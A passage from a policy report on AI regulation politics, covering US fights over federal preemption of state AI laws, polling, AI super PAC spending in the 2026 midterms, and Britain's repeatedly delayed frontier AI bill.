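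State officials had the most direct interest, since the ban would have taken away their powers. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the governors, which made the campaign hard to dismiss as Democratic. Republican senators also had to work with these governors in their home states.

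Child-safety advocacy best explains the timing. Parents whose children had died after online harm wrote to Congress, among them Megan Garcia, who was suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide. Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she said Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed preemptive laws of its own on child safety and privacy. She was therefore objecting to preemption without a federal replacement, and might have accepted preemption as part of a law that provided one.

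Some members of the public pressed senators directly. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* describes how the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty". Davis later told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted Senate offices 9,000 times, according to a copy of the interview on TechYes. If his count is right, they were a tiny share of the tens of millions of voters who opposed the ban, but senators heard from them on the decisive day.

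Public opinion probably helped. Few voters wanted the moratorium, so a Republican who sided with a governor or a grieving parent ran little risk of angering voters. But most voters would probably have opposed the moratorium in May too if pollsters had described it to them, and the House passed it anyway.

### The second attempt and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), and the attempt failed.

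Two surveys from that month show how much mentioning a military spending bill affected the answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* asked voters, through the pollster YouGov, whether they supported Congress using such a bill to stop states regulating AI, and 57% were opposed and 19% in favour. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) asked 14,928 adults a plainer question that didn't mention a military bill, and 36% were opposed and 34% in favour. Among people who took a side, opposition was 75% in the first survey and 51% in the second. The first survey covered voters and the second covered adults, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap. Many respondents to the first survey may have disliked the tactic as much as the policy.

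Demand Progress, a progressive group campaigning against preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters in the same week. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 52% thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they should not. Respondents had first answered questions about their distrust of technology companies and the industry's influence over policy, which probably raised the 52% figure.

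| Survey | What it asked about | For overriding states | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | The ten-year moratorium | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Preemption in a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states should be allowed to make AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | The federal government blocking state AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% |

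In December Trump turned to an executive order. According to The Donut's *The great AI regulation debate* (2025), it called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" without setting one, authorised the attorney general to sue states over AI laws and directed regulators to withhold broadband funds from states with laws deemed too restrictive. It also directed officials to draft a national framework for Congress.

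An executive order can expose a state to lawsuits and lost funding for keeping a law, and it may discourage other states from passing similar ones, but it can't repeal the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, contested each federal move that followed. In late November 2026 it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

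The order did not make preemption more popular. When YouGov (2026) repeated its plain question to 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April, 40% opposed preemption, 31% supported it and 30% were not sure. The change since November could be partly due to chance, as the second sample was much smaller. In the same survey, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated. Many people who want more rules therefore have no firm view on which level of government should make them.

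### Preemption as an election issue

Demand Progress also asked how people would react if their member of Congress supported blocking state AI laws. 46% said they would be less likely to vote for that member, and 30% said more likely. But respondents couldn't choose "no difference", which was the most common answer when AIPI asked Californians about SB 1047 in 2024.

Demand Progress overstated another result in a press release, which said that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. The pollster asked that question only of people who had identified themselves as Democrats, so the figure can't describe independents in general.

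*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) provides better evidence from a survey experiment on almost 6,200 Americans, conducted for the Institute for Family Studies. The researchers told each respondent about one candidate, whose party and position they chose at random, and asked whether the position made the respondent more or less likely to support that candidate. One position was support for limiting state AI regulation.

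Democratic-leaning voters reacted badly to preemption. Republican-leaning voters were roughly neutral nationally, but in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 they were less willing to support a Republican who favoured it, while in Democratic states they were more willing. A likely explanation is that preemption overrides Republican legislatures in the Trump states and Democratic legislatures in the Democratic ones. Cruz had accused some opponents of wanting to use "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI".

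This fits the 2025 revolt, since Blackburn and Sanders both come from strongly Republican states. It doesn't prove that they feared their voters, and Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people often misjudge what would change their vote. But a Republican senator from Tennessee had more reason to worry about preemption than national polling of Republicans would suggest.

### The Great American AI Act

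On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would put federal rules in place of the state laws it cancelled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives its main terms:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight.
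- Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but could still regulate how people use and deploy them.
- State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

The draft would also require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It was stricter on audits and penalties than SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which don't require audits and fine companies per violation. The states had weakened their own laws so much that even a fairly modest federal bill could be stricter.

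A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill does not distinguish between federalizing those laws and preempting them. It would also cancel a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Whether a state law survived would depend largely on where development ends and deployment begins. Requiring companies to build a shutdown mechanism into a model looks like regulating development, while ordering them to stop a model already on sale looks like regulating deployment. California's proposed shutdown law would do both, so a court might uphold only half of it. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, warned that companies would use the same uncertainty to attack laws on chatbots and discrimination.

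Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Carson objected that the bill turned a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. The objection is serious even if the federal rules are stricter at first, because AI may change a good deal in three years and Congress acts slowly. But the preemption would expire after those three years, giving Congress a reason to revisit the law.

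#### Surveys in the sponsors' districts

On the day the draft appeared, the Tech Oversight Project released surveys of likely voters in both sponsors' districts, 866 in Obernolte's and 637 in Trahan's. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports these results:

| Result | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
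| Oppose weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backs weakening them | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening state chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |

These figures are weak evidence of public opinion on the bill. The interviews took place in May, before the text was public, and the release describes the issue as "weakening" state laws, which few people would favour. A question that also mentioned federal audits and daily fines could have produced a very different result. The surveys do show that Trahan had more to lose than Obernolte, because her constituents were more hostile and her party's allies were leading the opposition.

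House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The draft was still not law in December 2026.

### The case for a single standard

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws slow American companies and help China. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force that summer and nearly 1,000 pending proposals. Forty states enacted AI measures in 2025, according to LexisNexis (2025).

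Another argument for overriding state laws is fairness. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so California's rules can in effect bind a company's customers in Texas, who had no vote on them. Some frontier risks are also national. A state can't easily use classified information to test whether a model could help build a weapon, and a model that attacks computer networks can do so across state borders.

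The patchwork argument is strongest for companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care and must follow different rules in each state. It is weaker for frontier developers, because only three states had frontier safety laws in June 2026, and New York had copied much of California's. The Great American AI Act would therefore have preempted the state laws that conflicted least, while leaving most rules on how AI is used in place. Its supporters could reply that it is easier to agree on one standard before 20 states have passed their own.

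### Whether voters would accept the exchange

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose among three approaches to state AI laws. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules without that limit, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, and 14% were unsure. The first option was the most popular in every party, and even among Republicans only 20% would bar state laws.

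AIPI adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the first and third groups would support an equally accurate conclusion, that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once Congress had acted. The middle option doesn't specify whether the federal law has to be strong, or whether states could still go further than it does. Some people who chose it may only have meant that somebody should regulate AI in the meantime.

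Support for preemption is lower when a pollster asks about those details. In the Demand Progress survey, 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could exceed, while 34% wanted a single national standard. Republicans preferred a single standard by 46% to 38%. When the next question specified that the federal standard would include transparency requirements for major AI companies, 31% supported preventing states from regulating, and 56% would still let them add rules.

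Preemption had about the same support in that survey whether respondents read about no federal rules (35%), a national standard (34%) or a national standard with transparency requirements (31%). Transparency requirements may have been too small a concession to win more support. The survey was also a poor test of a compromise, because respondents had just read several questions that presented preemption as a Republican plan to change a military bill, and about a third of the original sample didn't answer the last two questions.

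Polls give mixed evidence on which level of government voters prefer to regulate AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI. But according to Public Citizen, 53% of voters in the Echelon survey trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate it appropriately. A person could hold both views, wanting a national law but doubting that this Congress would write a good one.

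None of these surveys measured support for the trade that would matter most, in which states would give up their frontier laws and Congress would require testing before release, with power to block a dangerous model. The Senate draft of September 2026 came close to that trade before the talks collapsed. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain, even if a federal standard becomes more likely.

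## The 2026 congressional elections

A bill that most of the public supports can still fail if legislators don't expect to lose votes by blocking it. On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and Democrats took both chambers from the Republicans. Groups on each side of the debate over AI rules spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaigns, and many candidates ran against data centers. But there is little evidence that voters rewarded or punished candidates for their positions on human control of AI.

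### Where AI ranked

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 1,502 registered voters were asked what they cared about, and AI came last of 13 issues. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide its future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. That agreement isn't surprising, since few people would choose billionaires over the public. The ranking is more credible because it did not help the cause of Alex Bores, a New York politician who had campaigned on AI safety and founded the new organisation the poll was conducted for.

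A Fox News poll from May seems to contradict this. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% of the 1,002 registered voters polled called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. 80% said regulation should put protecting the public first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. Voters under 30 were again less concerned, with 69% calling regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over.

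Both results can be true, because Fox's respondents judged AI regulation on its own, while a ranking requires respondents to choose among issues. In October, 84% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), only slightly more than Fox's 77% for AI regulation. But when voters had to name the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten named the economy (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*). In an October NBC News poll, 3% named AI data centers (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*). The comparison is rough, since a voter who feared losing control of AI might not have chosen an option about data centers.

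AI also ranked low in other surveys. AP-NORC, which found that about eight in ten adults wanted AI under human control, also found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI as concerns before the election, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research poll of more than 6,000 people, though it had gained more importance than any other issue.

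Senior congressional staff also ranked AI low among voters' concerns. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of them included AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers. A legislator with such advisers would have seen little electoral risk in letting an AI bill die.

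### The money on each side

Most of the election money aimed at influencing AI policy went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry-backed network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

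Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The condition may have had a limited effect, because a donation that pays for a group's other work can free more of its remaining funds for campaigns.

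Trackers differ on total spending because they count different groups. Stan cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage counts $72.3 million up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. Supporters of regulation outspent the industry by more than 50%. The pro-regulation total also includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which try to make AI companies' money a liability for the candidates it helps. Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent.

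These totals measure spending by groups with an interest in AI policy, but many of their advertisements were about something else. For example, a super PAC that cares only about AI rules can pay for a film about a candidate's character, made without AI. The totals do not measure spending on AI-generated advertising, such as a video about taxes that a candidate makes with AI.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) also counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns ran advertisements about technology, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two advertisements from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The most common advertisements in 2026 linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers or called for a pause on data centers,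 but most brought up AI to talk about prices and political favours.

Tech Oversight argues that the more than 130 campaigns that used this message must have had evidence that it worked, because campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. The argument has some merit, but campaigns also copy each other, and the group has long campaigned against the power of technology companies. Reason cites conflicting evidence from shortly before the election, when operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were doing poorly with voters.

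#### Why win rates mislead

Of the first 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed, 25 won their primaries, one lost, and two have yet to face voters. A group can achieve a record like this by funding candidates who were going to win anyway, so the record does not by itself show that the group influenced the results.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the win rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI groups took as their model. Fairshake claimed success in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Wins by safe candidates don't show that the money changed a result, though donating to them can still buy goodwill.

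Leading the Future also turned to safe seats, spending most of its roughly $10 million in the general election on candidates who faced little opposition, Stan reports. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who attributes the caution to the public's growing dislike of AI. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

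### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The AI groups spent far more on the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan than on any other race. One of the candidates was Bores, the state Assembly member who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to stop him because of his work on that bill, and to oppose other politicians who followed his example. According to Sledge's figures, the two main networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

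Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and groups that favoured regulation spent $18 million to $19 million supporting him. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. On 23 June, Bores finished second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote in a five-way race.

Few of the attacks on Bores seem to have been about AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that three of the five advertisements in one commercial break during a televised debate were about him. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. One of the replies used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC sent to destroy him. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal from a supporter, argues that his opponents avoided AI safety because their position was so unpopular, and instead attacked him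 for having worked at the data company Palantir. The author is not neutral, but the Think Big advertisement fits that description. Voters who turned against Bores because of the campaign were therefore not necessarily voting against AI regulation.

They also didn't get an opponent of regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data center construction, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Because the top two candidates both supported the same safety law, the result can't show whether voters reward or punish such support.

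#### Rival explanations

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had more than $18 million of advertising supporting him and several months to become better known, either of which could have produced much of his rise in the polls.

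There is little independent evidence of the advertisements' effect. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that in March, Public First had a poll showing Bores in the lead, while Leading the Future had one that did not. Each network had a reason to publicise results that suited it.

Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, considered the result an embarrassment for Bores's backers. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Brad Carson, co-leader of Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores,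 because Lasher's moratorium could hurt the industry more.

The simplest explanation is that Lasher was a strong candidate. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win and that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had backed him with $10 million. In that case, the AI groups may have spent about $27 million without changing who won, although nobody can know what would have happened if only one side had spent.

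The race also mattered as a warning to other politicians. Kovacevich told Fortune that Leading the Future spends partly so that anyone who promotes regulation without the industry's input will expect an attack, while Public First spends partly so that they will expect help. Calvin thinks the attack stopped frightening people once the other side responded with more than twice as much money. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Still, Bores lost, and a legislator considering a similar bill could not count on $18 million of support.

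Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his primary for the state Senate the same day. He had refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the Trump administration pressed him to, and he criticised AI super PACs during his campaign. This was a single state race, but it shows that a Republican could resist Trump on AI and still win a Republican primary.

### Congress seven weeks before the vote

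The summer's incidents gave Congress a reason to act before the election, but Republican leaders did not seem to feel much pressure from voters. Roll Call reports that in mid-September, while President Trump was calling the issue a "hoax", House Speaker Mike Johnson defended self-regulation and said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He and Trump were about to summon industry leaders to the White House, where the companies signed their voluntary accord two weeks later.

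Several sponsors promoted their bills the same week. Lori Trahan spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly, which also featured Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. She said the bill she wrote with Jay Obernolte should "just be the start", and that it would place AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies. Ted Lieu urged colleagues to support the AI Kill Switch Act.

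Democrats were also divided. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, although some of his members disliked her bill because it would preempt state laws.

Thom Tillis, the Republican senator who had rejected the word "hoax", was retiring, so he faced neither a primary nor a general election. Other Republican senators had more to fear from Trump than from voters who ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns. Several people who attended the Republican senators' policy lunch on 15 September said the group did not discuss AI regulation in depth.

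### The general election

In November, Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, Gage reports. AI featured most clearly in South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. This was the most the industry network spent on any competitive general-election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But the nickname referred to data centers, not to testing or controlling AI models, and Republicans also lost many other races that night.

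Data centers also became an issue in Ohio, which had one of the year's most competitive Senate races, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. The race also involved cryptocurrency, an industry that had spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate.

The two AI networks backed candidates from both parties, so readers can compare the effect of party with that of a network's support. The table covers the general-election candidates Gage names, except those that Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

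| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |
| Public First (stronger safeguards) | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Won: Pete Ricketts. Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, whom the industry supported, beat Singer, whom Public First supported. Party therefore predicted the results far better than which AI network had paid for advertisements. The sample is small, and a network's support is only a rough guide to a candidate's own views on AI.

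Some of the winners will matter to AI policy regardless of why voters elected them. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, will represent San Francisco in the House. Rutinel ran in Colorado on a platform that included AI regulation.

All the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost. Gage counts 11 defeats, but both groups targeted Husted, so 10 candidates lost, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, though local reasons might.

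Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, which was the more popular position. She lost despite $810,000 of support from Alliance for a Better Future, a group that favours the AI industry. She might have lost by more if she had supported the ban.

### Whether AI moved votes

The case that AI influenced the elections rests mostly on data centers. Over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas,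 Ohio and Georgia after campaigning for strict limits on data centers.

The exit poll has the same weakness as the Fox poll because voters could call several things a major factor. EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports that about half also described the cost of living and government corruption as crucial to their choice for Congress. About four in ten said they had voted to oppose Trump. These motives overlap, especially since voters' main complaint about data centers was the price of electricity.

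Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but the issue may not have changed how they voted. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Many Democrats who opposed one would have voted for their party anyway. To measure the issue's effect on votes, a pollster would need to follow the same people through the campaign, or vary a candidate's position in an experiment, as Toscano and Stone did with preemption.

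An exit poll that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). A party can have a large advantage on an issue that changes few votes, particularly in a year when its opponents are generally unpopular.

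Advertising data seem to point the other way. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that campaigns advertise most heavily in close races, where candidates would have smaller margins than those in safe seats even if the advertisements had helped them.

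Local ballot measures are the best evidence that voters will act on their dislike of data centers. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan and Gage (Reason counts 39). Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning, and almost 20 were in Ohio. The places that voted were probably more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole. But opposition there survived real campaigns, unlike much of the support for gun background checks in 2016.

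None of this shows that voters chose candidates because of pre-release testing, off switches or licensing. A person who voted for a local data center ban may also want frontier models tested, but the ballot had no question about testing. The Democrats' victory is also not a mandate for a particular AI law, since most of their voters had other reasons for supporting them.

### Bills for the new Congress

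Democrats can act on AI without such an instruction. From January, they will decide which bills reach committees and the floor, and their voters broadly support oversight even if they didn't vote on that basis. Within a week of the election, Democrats were preparing AI legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The proposals would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, strengthen consumer protection and possibly clarify when an AI company is responsible for harm. Democrats also planned to address data center development. Lieu's own planned bill covers testing too.

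A testing law sets out what a company must do before it releases a model, and somebody has to write the tests and keep them up to date. A liability law lets the company choose its own precautions but makes it pay if they fail. Liability needs no new regulator, and it can cover dangers that the test writers didn't anticipate. It works less well when victims can't prove which model harmed them, or when a disaster costs more than the company could pay.

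AIPI's polls suggest that required review and developers' liability would both start with majority support. But AIPI's questions did not describe the bills Democrats are now writing, and opponents have not yet campaigned against those bills.

Democrats will need Republican support to make these bills law, because most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The election removed some of the most likely Republican partners. Public First backed five Republicans in the races Gage names, and four of them lost. Tillis is also leaving the Senate. Republicans who kept safe seats have more reason to worry about a primary challenger with Trump's support than about a general election.

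## Britain's promised AI bill

Labour promised an AI bill in 2024 and won a majority of more than 170 seats, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced one. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it introduces, and by convention the unelected House of Lords doesn't vote down a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. American bills on frontier models have to get past a Senate filibuster, a possible presidential veto and a dispute over the powers of the states. Britain's lack of an AI law suggests that American institutions alone don't explain the gap between polls and laws.

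### Two years of postponement

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, the government said more vaguely that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of those models, BusinessCloud reported, but the list of planned laws did not include an AI bill.

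In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. His narrow plan would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, more independence from ministers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. That month The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration.

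In June 2025 the paper reported a longer delay. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI, an issue on which the government had just lost several votes in the Lords. That bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

The next session opened on 13 May 2026, again without an AI bill, IAPP noted. According to DLA Piper (2026), the government had chosen instead to put AI provisions into reforms of particular sectors. One of the programme's few references to AI concerned looser rules. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a Regulating for Growth Bill would relax some safeguards for companies trying out AI tools in a supervised setting.

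### Where the pledge stood in late 2026

Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by the autumn, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Ministers then sent mixed signals. Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reports that in September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing rules would always be enough.

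But at Labour's party conference, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also doesn't address most of the problem, since the frontier models British people use come from abroad.

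Narayan (2026) set out the official position on 12 October in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. He accepted that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He announced plans for responding to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. He did not announce a separate AI bill. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that no country could deal with these challenges alone.

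A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules and a consultation will follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece by Smith (2026), interprets the amendment much more broadly. In her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre used its model.

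If Smith is right, the cyber bill would give ministers considerable power over testing. But they could choose whether to use it, whereas the manifesto promised binding rules for every frontier AI company. The bill had still not become law at the end of November.

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any legal right for the state to examine models, any duty to produce safety evidence before release, and any power to stop a deployment. AISI is not a regulator and depends on the companies' cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access to new models or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

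Burnham answered with a general aim, telling senior MPs on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its four guardrails include independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, but no AI bill. Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*.

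Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

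### What British polls asked

The measure Reynolds rejected is close to the most popular one in British polling. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence and so had a stake in the answers. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a survey of 3,513 UK residents jointly with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

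| Sponsor | Proposal or statement | Agree | Aim or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Developers should have to prove their systems are safe before release | 87% | Measure |
| ControlAI | The law should prohibit AI that can escape its environment | 75% | Measure |
| ControlAI | The law should prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% | Measure |
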